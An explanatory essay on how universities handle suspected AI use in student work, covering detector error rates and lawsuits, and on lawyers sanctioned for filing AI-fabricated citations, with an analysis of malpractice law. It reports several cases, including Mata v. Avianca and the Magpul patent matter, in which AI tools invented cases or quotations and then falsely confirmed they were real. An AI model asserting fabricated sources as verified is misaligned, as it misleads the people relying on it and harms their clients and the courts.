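The difference between Newby's tutor and the other student's is permission, which changes what an examiner can assume about the work. Disclosure corrects that assumption in a particular case. A student who writes on the cover sheet that a coach drafted the chapter may have broken a rule, and may get a zero because there is little of their own to mark, but they haven't misled the examiner. The timing of disclosure also matters. In another of the published cases, a student left AI off the declaration form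 for a dissertation and didn't admit using it until examiners asked questions in a viva (an oral exam). The student complained of getting no credit for honesty, but the OIA found the mark of zero reasonable.

The purpose of a task is a good guide to which kinds of help a rule should allow. If a French course marks grammar, a coach that corrects the grammar supplies what the examiner is trying to measure, whereas the same corrections to a chemistry report do little harm. But students often don't know exactly what an examiner wants to measure, so purpose is a poor basis for punishing them when no rule exists.

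The master's student whose coach wrote most of a thesis chapter, including its central argument, would have a weak defence against a misconduct charge under most rules. Examiners read a thesis partly to find out whether its author can construct an argument. If the student had declared the coach's part, the examiners could have failed the chapter without accusing the student of misconduct.

### Three kinds of rule

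The strictest rules forbid AI unless a teacher allows it. The instructions for a 2024 doctoral exam at the University of Minnesota barred "any sort of Artificial Intelligence tools, such as ChatGPT", as quoted in the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *Order of Dismissal* (2025). Such a ban clearly covers chatbots, but less clearly covers everyday software that now contains AI. Notre Dame handled ten cases over the writing aid Grammarly in May 2024 and then decided that Grammarly counts as generative AI. It told faculty in August but had sent no mass message to students when the student newspaper asked, according to The Observer's *University classifies Grammarly as generative AI* (2024). All ten cases ended without disciplinary action, which seems right since many students must have thought of Grammarly as a spellchecker.

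Other universities vary how much AI use they allow by task. The AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues revised in 2024, has five levels: no AI, AI for planning, AI as a collaborator, full use of AI, and exploration of new uses. A teacher picks the level that suits the assignment. Waterloo's policy similarly leaves each instructor to define which aids are unauthorised. The same use of AI can therefore be misconduct in one course and allowed in another. Students can also easily break the rules by accident, because a student who asks a coach for a plan may get finished paragraphs as well.

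The most permissive rule lets students use AI freely as long as they say so. The University of Sydney's open lane comes close to this. The university in the dissertation case asked students to "declare any use of AI when submitting their dissertation" and briefly describe it, but also banned some uses. A disclosure rule relies on students remembering which ideas came from the coach, and Zindulka and colleagues found that people often don't. A false declaration may therefore be an honest mistake unless the student had a log to check.

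In *Talk is cheap* (2025), Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu object to all such rules for unsupervised work. They distinguish discursive changes, which only tell students what they may do, from structural changes, which alter how students have to do the task. Traffic-light schemes and graded scales are discursive. A limit that the teacher can't check doesn't make the mark better evidence of ability. Liu helped design Sydney's two-lane scheme, which applies the same argument.

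The argument is convincing about what a mark can prove, but the rules can still be useful. Many students follow instructions, and a teacher may want them to draft without AI because drafting is how they learn. A university also can't fairly punish a student who is caught or confesses unless it already had a rule. The student who didn't declare the AI use in the dissertation lost partly because the university could show that it had explained its policy, including in an earlier misconduct case against the same student. But such a rule mostly catches students who are careless or honest.

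### Three lawsuits

Courts have reviewed several of these accusations.

| Case | Accusation and penalty | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| *Harris v. Adams*, Massachusetts | A pupil at Hingham High School used AI text in a history project; detention and a lower grade | A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in November 2024; in December the family planned to continue |
| Haishan Yang and the University of Minnesota | A doctoral student used AI in a qualifying exam; expulsion | Yang lost in federal court in October 2025 and in a state appeal in February 2026, when some other suits remained open |
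| *Newby v. Adelphi University*, New York | A first-year student's essay was AI-generated; a zero and a compulsory plagiarism workshop | A state judge annulled the finding in January 2026; Adelphi said it was evaluating the decision |

None of these courts held its own trial on whether the student had used AI. Judges generally leave academic decisions to educators and ask whether the school had some reasonable basis and followed a fair process. In Hingham, the judge said it was not the job of federal courts to set aside school administrators' decisions, according to Hingham Anchor's *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*. Yang's loss and Newby's win therefore don't prove whether either student cheated.

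### Did the student know the rule?

The Harris family argued that the school had no rule against what their son did. According to The Washington Times (2024), the 2023–24 student handbook didn't mention AI in its section on cheating, but the next year's did. Education Week reports that the family's lawsuit described him as using AI to prepare an outline and do research. He lost a place in the National Honor Society, at least for a time.

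Judge Paul Levenson thought the general rule against plagiarism was enough for a student to know not to pass off text from an outside source, including an AI, as his own, according to JD Journal. Gizmodo's *Judge Rules in Favor of School That Gave Student a Bad Grade* reports that the boy's English teacher had also given a lesson on AI and academic integrity and handed out written instructions. Levenson found in his opinion that the boy and his partner had copied and pasted AI text, including citations to books that don't exist. The revision history showed about 52 minutes of work on the document, compared with seven to nine hours for most of the class.

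The ruling gives schools less support than it may seem to. Anyone who has been taught not to copy can work out that copying from a chatbot is also forbidden, so an old plagiarism rule covers drafts and finished results fairly well. But students can't work out from that rule that asking for a hint or an outline is forbidden. The court record was also preliminary, as Fisher Phillips' *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case* points out, and the family could still gather more evidence.

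Yang had no such argument, because the exam instructions named ChatGPT. The OIA's *Casework note* tells universities to explain with similar clarity what use of AI they accept, often course by course. When they accuse a student, they should say in writing which rule the student may have broken and why they think so.

### Why a detector score is weak proof

An ordinary plagiarism checker shows an examiner the page that a student copied, but an AI detector gives only a score, based on patterns such as uniform sentence structure. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* explains that this score can't establish where the text came from. The score also can't show whether the student used AI in a permitted way.

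Even a fairly accurate detector can lead to accusations against many innocent people. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80% of those 100 but wrongly flags 2% of the other 900. It flags 98 essays in total, 80 written by AI and 18 by students, so about 18% of the flagged students are innocent. The 2% is the share of honest students who are flagged, but people easily mistake it for the share of flagged students who are honest.

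A detector might catch 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flag 2% of the others. If AI wrote only 20 of 1,000 essays, the detector would flag 16 of those and about 20 written by students, so most of the accused students would be innocent. If AI wrote half of the essays, only about 2% of the accused would be innocent.

In the next table, AI still writes 10% of the essays and the detector still catches 80% of those, but the share of honest essays it flags varies.

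| Honest essays wrongly flagged | Basis for the figure | Flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Invented, for an excellent detector | 1% |
| 1% | The upper limit Turnitin has claimed for its detector | 10% |
| 2% | The example above | 18% |
| 61% | Average of seven detectors on essays by non-native English speakers | 87% |

The last figure comes from an experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) with 91 essays from an English-language test. The same detectors rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors can be much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors on a large collection of texts and found that the best, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both missing AI text and flagging human text. But Steptoe also cites a 2025 study by Murdock and Tadinada, who concluded that detectors can't reliably spot AI text that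 an AI has rewritten. A university would need error rates for its own students' writing and for the models those students use now. Newsday reports that Turnitin advertises accuracy of 96% or more, but that isn't enough, because one overall figure doesn't separate missed cheating from false accusations.

Universities usually need only to find misconduct more likely than not. The detector in the example could be defended under that standard, since a flagged student there is 82% likely to have cheated. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a famous reason to hesitate in 1977. If 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 paid, any given spectator probably sneaked in, yet it seems unjust to make one of them pay damages on that basis alone. A detector score is better evidence because it depends on what the student wrote. But a student can't cross-examine it, and the 82% is an average that may be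 badly wrong for someone whose first language isn't English.

Further evidence can help separate the innocent from the guilty. Suppose 15 of the 18 innocent students can produce notes and earlier drafts, and 8 of the 80 guilty ones can fake them. Then 15 of the 23 students with drafts are innocent (65%), compared with 3 of the 75 without (4%). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a panel loses useful evidence if it refuses to look at drafts. A second detector usually helps less, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

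Detectors can mislead students too. An MBA student complained that their dissertation feedback was generic and that a detector had found it partly AI-generated. The OIA thought it reasonable for the university to give more weight to the marker's own account, because detectors can be unreliable.

### Other evidence

Graders in Minnesota compared Yang's exam answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and some exact matches, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). They also thought the answers were unlike his earlier writing and included ideas the course hadn't covered. He denied using AI and replied with a 35-page defence.

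Accounts of Yang's expulsion hearing differ on how much it relied on an AI detector. *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (Minding the Campus, 2025) claims that the hearing relied heavily on GPTZero, but *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel didn't rely on detector evidence. An AI-probability score was admitted over Yang's objection, which may explain the disagreement. The panel based its finding on the graders' judgment, irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that this was substantial evidence.

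Matching phrases are better evidence than a score because both sides can read them. How much they prove depends on how often an honest student would write the same thing. A long match in unusual wording would be hard to explain innocently, but a shared list of textbook headings would mean very little. ChatGPT and a well-prepared student may also both use the standard example for a standard question, so a panel should check how closely the other candidates' answers resemble ChatGPT's before it expels anyone.

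Invented references were probably strong evidence of misconduct in Hingham, but a postgraduate in one of the English and Welsh cases said that the false references came from working with a large number of sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university treated the false references as a strong sign of AI use without explaining why it rejected this evidence. It offered to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns.

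A viva can also mislead, because a student may answer poorly about an essay they wrote but have since forgotten. One international student did badly when questioned about coursework flagged by Turnitin, and said that too much time had passed since writing it. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the university had relied on the viva alone and never asked how the student had done the work.

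### A fair hearing

Newby won mainly because of how Adelphi treated him. His professor reported the essay after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated, and also said it didn't sound like him or any college student. Newby's parents ran it through two other detectors, and both classified it as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer found against him and then rejected his appeal. The professor told Newby by email that the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

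In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber of the Nassau County Supreme Court, a trial court, called Adelphi's finding against Newby "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record. Adelphi had ignored the results from the other two detectors and denied Newby the adviser its own rules promised. His appeal was not meaningful because it went to the person who had made the original decision.

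These points about procedure are stronger than the judge's reading of the email. She thought it undermined the accusation, but the professor seems mainly to have been explaining how to appeal, and didn't clearly say he had changed his mind. The decision also doesn't show that the parents' detectors are reliable. A panel that accepts one detector's score has to consider conflicting scores, but it could reasonably decide that none is conclusive.

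Yang got a much fuller hearing. An advocate represented him, he could question witnesses, five faculty members and students heard the case, and a vice provost considered his appeal. He complained that a link to some of the AI evidence arrived only at the end of the hearing, but the appeal court noted that he had known about the evidence and charges for months. The chair stopped his advocate from generating new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, saying that the panel doesn't create new evidence. That is defensible if a student had time to run the test beforehand, but if the university's own comparison is central to its case, a panel would do better to adjourn and let the student test it properly.

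The federal judge found that Yang's treatment met the constitutional requirements, which bind public universities, and that his procedural claims were also premature. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed with prejudice Yang's claim that the decision itself was arbitrary, meaning he can't bring that claim again. Adelphi is private, so Newby's case depended instead on whether the university had acted rationally and followed its own rules.

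The OIA puts the burden of proof on the university and expects it to share all the relevant evidence, including detector reports, before a student has to respond. It also asks universities to consider whether they are mistaking the effects of a disability or of writing in a second language for signs of AI. In one case, an autistic student had supplied plans and notes for an essay, but the panel didn't properly consider them and compared the essay with other work without showing the student all of that work. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then decided that there had been no misconduct. In the case about the outside tutor, the panel wrongly said that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, when the transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms.

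An ombudsman picks cases like these for their lessons, so they don't show how often universities make mistakes. In the summary of its annual report, the OIA said that AI was not "an area of rapid growth" in its casework in 2025. It has suggested that students who receive a warning or some teaching instead of a heavy penalty may have less reason to complain.

Universities do impose heavy penalties. Imperial College London's *Use of AI in Academic Misconduct Cases* lists 14 cases for 2024–25, and the university found 12 of them proven. It gave three of those students zero for the whole year, with a chance to retake it, and expelled another. Yang also lost his immigration status in the United States when he was expelled. A panel can impose penalties like these after finding that AI use was only slightly more likely than not, the same standard it would use to send someone to a workshop. The OIA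 therefore asks universities to explain why a lesser penalty wouldn't be enough. When the evidence barely meets that standard, a supervised retake would often be fairer than expulsion, because it lets an innocent student earn the mark and doesn't give a guilty one credit for the coach's work.

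## Professional negligence by someone who relied on a coach

A student who hands in a coach's work without checking it mostly risks their own degree, but a lawyer who does so can lose a client's case. The client may then want compensation, which neither a fine paid to the court nor a suspended licence provides.

### Sanctions, discipline and malpractice

Arleesha Wilson, a lawyer in Cleveland, has faced all three of the largely independent consequences that careless work can bring: a court sanction, professional discipline and liability for malpractice. In 2025 a federal judge ordered her to pay $7,500 as a sanction, a penalty for misconduct in a case, because her brief against the city cited four cases that an AI had invented. When the judge asked for copies of the four, she sent 1,395 pages of other cases. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio disciplined her by suspending her indefinitely.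 A couple she had represented in a dispute over a roof also won $625,000 from her for malpractice, a professional's negligence that causes a client loss, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). That award, by far the largest sum she owes, was for ordinary neglect of a client and had nothing to do with AI.

| | Sanction | Discipline | Malpractice claim |
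|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually starts it | The judge or the opponent | A regulator or bar association | The client |
| What it is about | Conduct in one case | Fitness to practise | The client's loss |
| Must the client have lost anything? | No | No | Yes |
| Usual outcome | A fine, the opponent's fees, sometimes the end of the case | Anything from a reprimand to disbarment | Damages paid to the client |

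Discipline in one court can lead to discipline in another. In June the federal appeals court for the western states suspended Mike Singh Sethi for six months over a brief with AI hallucinations and false statements about how he had used AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals then imposed a matching suspension in the immigration courts (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*). In November the Justice Department's ethics office revealed that it had referred two department attorneys for possible discipline over their use of AI (ABA Journal, 2026, *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use*).

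### The case within a case

A client who sues for malpractice has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the lawyer owed this client reasonable care.
2. Breach: the lawyer did not take the care that a reasonably competent lawyer would have taken.
3. Causation: the client would have done better if the lawyer had taken that care.
4. Loss: the difference is worth a sum of money that the court can estimate.

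Duty is rarely in doubt, because the client hired the lawyer. Breach is fairly easy to prove if the lawyer filed an invented precedent without looking it up. A finding that the lawyer broke an ethics rule helps the client's case but doesn't decide it, because under the American Bar Association's Model Rules a violation should not by itself give anyone a claim.

Most of the difficulty is in proving causation. The client has to show how the original lawsuit would have ended with a careful lawyer, which American lawyers call the "case within a case". The malpractice court hears whatever evidence survives from the old dispute. The lawyer, who argued for the client in the original lawsuit, now has a strong incentive to argue that the claim was hopeless.

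Suppose the lawyer with the AI-drafted brief had a client with a $200,000 claim, and the judge dismissed the claim because of invented citations. How much the client can recover depends on how strong the claim was and on which of two rules the court uses.

| Chance of winning with a proper brief | More-likely-than-not rule | Loss-of-chance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| 40% | $0 | $80,000 |

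Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the client gets the whole sum if they would probably have won and nothing otherwise, so a client with a 60% chance recovers in full and one with a 40% chance gets nothing. Under a loss-of-chance rule, the court treats the lost chance itself as the client's loss and multiplies it by the value of the claim.

If ten clients each had a 60% chance of winning $200,000, careful lawyers would have won about six of the claims, worth $1.2 million. The more-likely-than-not rule makes the negligent lawyers compensate all ten clients in full, for a total of $2 million. If each client's chance was 40%, the rule makes the lawyers pay nothing, although about four clients would have won a total of $800,000. The loss-of-chance rule gets both totals right, but it gives each client a sum that no court would have awarded in the original case.

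Most American states, including California and New York, use the more-likely-than-not rule for lost lawsuits. In *Daugert v. Pappas* (1985), a lawyer missed the deadline for asking Washington State's highest court to review a case. A jury put the chance of success there at 20% and the client got 20% of the damages, but that court reversed the award. Two years earlier, it had let a patient's family sue over a reduced chance of surviving cancer.

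Courts in England and Wales can compensate a client for the loss of a chance. In *Kitchen v Royal Air Force Association* (1958), solicitors missed the deadline for a widow's claim over her husband's electrocution, and she received £2,000 of a possible £3,000. The client must still prove what they themselves would more likely than not have done, such as bringing an honest claim. Courts in Canada and Australia have also valued lost lawsuits as chances, and French law has long compensated a *perte de chance*.

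Under both rules, it also matters how much the client could have collected, because a $200,000 judgment against a bankrupt company may be worth nothing, however badly the lawyer behaved.

### How courts arrived at a duty to read

Judges could deal with AI filings under existing law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Roberto Mata sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and got several cases that did not exist. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether they were real, it replied that they were. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases.

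Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself, and that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when the airline raised it. Instead, they stood by the cases. Castel also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late under the treaty that governs international flights. Mata would therefore have found it hard to prove that the invented cases caused him any loss.

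In June 2025, an English court dealt together with two matters in which lawyers had cited nonexistent cases. In *Ayinde*, a barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council cited five such cases. She denied using AI, and the judges did not believe her account of where the cases came from. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on research the client had done himself with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for the accuracy of legal research. They referred the lawyers to their regulators and told the heads of chambers and law firms to take practical measures, because guidance alone had failed.

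In September 2025 a California appeals court stated the duty more exactly. Amir Mostafavi, the lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, wrote a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, ran the result through other AI systems to look for errors and filed it without reading it again. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, according to AI Standard of Care, a website on AI and professional liability. The court fined him $10,000 and said that no court paper should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. It refused to award the other side legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

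Since the Sixth Circuit (2026) decided *United States v. Farris* in April, lawyers can no longer excuse errors in a brief by saying they bought a proper legal tool. Steven Howe, the publicly funded lawyer for John Farris's appeal against his prison sentence, had a staff member upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel and generate drafts of the briefs. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, the main brief contained inaccurate quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. Howe said he had never before used CoCounsel this way for an appeal.

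Howe's mistake was natural, because people expect a legal publisher's product to be accurate. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those tests are now old, and current tools should do better. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes another case, in which an outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm wrongly believed both that her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and that it checked its own citations. Nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings.

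### Who loses when the brief is bad

The judges in *Farris* removed Howe, refused to pay him and ordered that a new lawyer be appointed to start again. They took care not to decide the appeal on the bad briefs. Farris lost time, which matters to someone in prison, but he kept his appeal.

Three weeks later, Laurie Ibach and Mark Campbell lost their case in Alabama. They had sued their uncle, accusing him of breaching his duties as trustee of trusts that their grandparents had created, and appealed after a trial court ruled for him without a trial. Their lawyer, W. Perry Hall, filed briefs full of citations that were wrong, irrelevant or invented. He apparently used AI for the briefs and again for his apology, according to Yellowhammer News' *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*.

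A divided Alabama Supreme Court dismissed the appeal. Writing for the court in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, McCool called the briefs grossly deficient under the rules for appeals. The court ordered Hall to pay $17,200 of the uncle's legal fees and double the costs of the appeal, and barred him from filing there again unless another lawyer co-signs, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026). None of that money goes to Ibach and Campbell. The court also referred Hall to the state bar.

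American courts generally hold civil clients to what their lawyers do, on the theory that the client chose the lawyer and can sue for malpractice. The theory works badly for a lost appeal. Suppose the family had a $200,000 claim, a 60% chance of getting the appeal court to revive their lawsuit, and then a 60% chance of winning at trial, which makes a 36% chance overall. A court that considers the two steps together would find that they would probably have lost and award nothing, while a court that considers each step separately would find that they would probably have succeeded at both and award the full $200,000. A loss-of-chance rule would award 36% of the claim, or $72,000.

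Dismissal also protects the opponent, who has already paid to answer a brief full of fabrications, and gives other lawyers a strong reason to check their work. But fee awards against the lawyer and the threat to the lawyer's licence do much the same. When a claim is reasonable but would probably fail, dismissing it under the more-likely-than-not rule leaves an innocent client with no remedy. The approach in *Farris* seems better whenever a new lawyer can repair the damage at the old lawyer's expense.

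Courts agree that lawyers must verify AI-generated work but disagree about how harshly to respond when they don't, the law firm Kegler Brown concluded from *Farris* and another federal appeals court's decision the same week. In June the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition over false AI-generated citations but in a separate case only struck out a response, according to *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (Buckley, 2026). A federal judge in New York ended a case over such citations and in October ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

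### A second AI as the checker

Brian Mitchell, a patent lawyer in San Francisco, thought he had checked his work. He was representing Magpul, which makes firearms accessories, in a patent suit over ammunition magazines. He had to propose definitions for ten terms in the patents and support them with passages from the patents' text and from the record of their examination at the patent office. He uploaded those documents and asked an AI to find the passages. He asked it to confirm that the quotations were word for word, then asked it to check again, and it did both. He then gave the results to a different AI, which missed the errors and, as he told the judge, "compounded the problem".

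Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that only two of Mitchell's 48 citations were real. The opposing lawyer thought this worse than inventing precedents, because Mitchell had in effect put made-up evidence before the court. Magpul brought in other lawyers, and Mitchell stepped down as lead lawyer. In August the US Patent and Trademark Office publicly reprimanded him in its first disciplinary order over the use of AI (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*). The Office had warned in earlier guidance that a lawyer who simply assumes an AI tool is accurate has not made a reasonable inquiry, as Kukkonen, Mishaga and Dhungana report.

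A second checker helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If a coach gets 5% of citations wrong and an independent checker misses a fifth of those, only 1% of citations are still wrong. But two language models can fail in the same way, especially if neither opens the document and both judge whether a quotation sounds right. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026), a commentary on the reprimand, is about the failure of the second AI. Mostafavi had also made the mistake of relying on a second AI to check the first in *Noland*.

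A much simpler tool, a text search, would have saved Mitchell. He had the documents on his computer, and searching them for the quoted words would have exposed nearly all of the fabrications within an hour, since a search finds only words that are in the documents, no matter what the user insists.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, compiled the best-known list of such cases. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). About two thirds come from the United States, where court records are easier to search. The total overstates the number of lawyers involved because the list also includes people who represented themselves.

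New cases have become less frequent this year.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases logged |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

The last figure will rise as the quarter ends and late reports come in. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. That is probably right if the cases are measured as a share of all court filings.

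The decline may also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that a federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements attributed to real cases. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer who had used AI to revise a brief corrected it by removing the quotation marks and leaving the false descriptions of the cases in place. Checking that a case exists would catch neither kind of error, so somebody has to read the case.

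Britain has fewer cases, but the number is growing. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

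### Why courts treat AI like a junior

Judges and ethics committees usually compare an AI coach to an assistant whose work a lawyer must supervise. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, set out this approach in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion isn't binding, but courts and state bars pay attention to it.

In the opinion, the ABA derives most of a lawyer's duties from existing rules. Lawyers must be competent, which includes having a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and can't do. They must protect clients' confidences, be honest with courts and charge only reasonable fees, so a lawyer who bills by the hour can't charge ten hours for drafting that the coach did in one. Managing partners must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure lawyers and other staff follow them. The duty to supervise non-lawyers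 comes from Model Rule 5.3, the rule at issue in *Farris*.

The comparison explains why "the AI made it up" is no better a defence than "my assistant made it up". It fits the moral view that using AI leaves the standard for blame unchanged. But a coach differs from a junior lawyer in ways that should make a supervisor more careful. Unlike a junior, it has no licence or anything else to lose, and it may answer falsely when asked whether it read a case, as Schwartz and Mitchell both discovered. It can also produce more text in a morning than a partner can read in a week, whereas a junior takes days to write a brief.

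The rule in *Noland* is stricter than the comparison implies. Partners don't normally reread every case that a trusted associate cites, and few people would call them negligent for it. The California court's wording requires somebody responsible for the filing to read each case. An associate can be that person, but a lawyer who relies on a coach may have no other human to do the reading, so the duty falls on whoever signs.

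### Drafter, signatory and firm

Several people may have handled the document, and courts have divided the blame among them in different ways. In 2025 lawyers at Morgan & Morgan, a large personal injury firm, filed motions in Wyoming that cited eight nonexistent cases from the firm's own AI platform. The lawyer who had used the AI paid a $3,000 fine and had to leave the case, according to Thomson Reuters. Two colleagues whose signatures were on the motions paid $1,000 each. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let one of those colleagues, T. Michael Morgan, appear in another case, partly because he had not shown that he had learned from the Wyoming case.

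In November a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. The fines make sense if the aim is to punish whoever had the best chance to prevent the error. But signing a document without time to read it is still a breach, and often excusing it would encourage last-minute filing.

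Sometimes a non-lawyer drafts what a lawyer files. The lawyer in *McCarthy v. DEA* filed legal authorities that a non-lawyer had summarised for him. He didn't check them, and after learning of the errors he filed another brief calling them "immaterial", according to FindLaw's *Stephen McCarthy, P.A., Petitioner v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*. In an Oregon dispute over a vineyard, a judge sanctioned two lawyers $110,000 for 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations, a record according to Fortune (2026). Jezebel's *You Might Want to Check That Your Lawyer Isn't Submitting AI Slop* reports that the judge saw "persuasive" evidence that the client had written the briefs. A lawyer who signs such a brief still answers to the court for it, but a client who wrote it would have much more trouble suing the lawyer, since in most places a court can reduce or refuse damages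 for the client's own fault.

The firm usually pays when a client wins damages, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work and firms carry the insurance. Rule 11 also makes the firm jointly responsible for sanctions over its lawyers' violations, unless the circumstances are exceptional. It is fair for firms to bear much of the cost, because they choose the tools, decide how many hours a junior gets to check a brief and profit from the time saved. A firm that gives associates a coach and then halves the time allowed for each brief has made an unchecked filing more likely.

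### Why few clients have sued

Clients' suits over AI filings are much harder to find than sanctions. No widely reported judgment has yet ordered a lawyer to compensate a client for a case lost because of a coach's fabrications. *Imagining Lawyer Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (National Law Review, June 2025) discussed such suits as a possibility and named none. Some clients may still have received money through private settlements, which insurers prefer.

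A negligence claim requires a loss caused by the lawyer's mistake, which explains much of the lack of such claims. Often the client has no loss that a court would recognize. Judges tend to let the lawyer file a corrected brief, or make the lawyer rather than the client pay the other side's fees, and the case then continues. Even if the client loses the case, the invented citations may not be the reason. A lawyer is more likely to end up with an invented precedent when no real one supports the argument, and a case without real support would probably have failed anyway. Mata's suit was filed too late, and the California court rejected Noland's appeal on its merits.

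Cost and timing also limit malpractice suits. A suit usually needs an expert witness and a second round of evidence about the original dispute, so it makes little sense for a $20,000 claim. Most AI filings date from 2025 or later, and a client often has to wait for the original case to end before suing. People who represented themselves have no lawyer to sue. In many states, convicted defendants must get the conviction overturned or prove their innocence before they can sue.

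A client would have a good malpractice case if the original claim was strong, a large sum was at stake and a judge explicitly blamed the dismissal on the AI filing. The judge did so in the Alabama case, but Ibach and Campbell would still need to prove that they should have won. In Michigan, a patient suing a hospital failed to get a new trial after the lawyer cited precedents that an AI had hallucinated. The appeals court ordered the lawyer to pay actual damages and expenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026). Such orders may cover smaller losses without a malpractice suit.

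### Negligence by leaving the coach switched off

Refusing to use AI could also become negligent for a lawyer. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device.

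Hand later expressed the underlying idea as a formula. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that in a $200,000 case an AI search has a 2% chance of finding a winning precedent that the lawyer would otherwise miss. P × L is $4,000. If the search and the time to check its results cost $700, a reasonable lawyer should run the search. If the chance is 0.2%, P × L is $400 and the lawyer can skip it.

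Courts usually give professionals more protection than tug owners, because they judge a lawyer or a doctor by what competent colleagues do. As long as many good lawyers work without AI, a client will struggle to prove that a lawyer was negligent not to use it. That protection weakens as more lawyers adopt AI. ABA Opinion 512 says that lawyers may conceivably have to use generative AI one day to do certain tasks competently. As early as 2018, an Ontario judge cut a winning party's claim for legal costs, remarking that AI would have reduced its lawyers' preparation time. The ruling concerned costs rather than negligence, but the judge relied on the same belief about what a sensible lawyer would do.

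Ordinary people seem ready to blame someone who rejects good advice from an AI. In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who received advice from an AI and whose treatment then harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, they did not judge the doctor more leniently for rejecting the advice.

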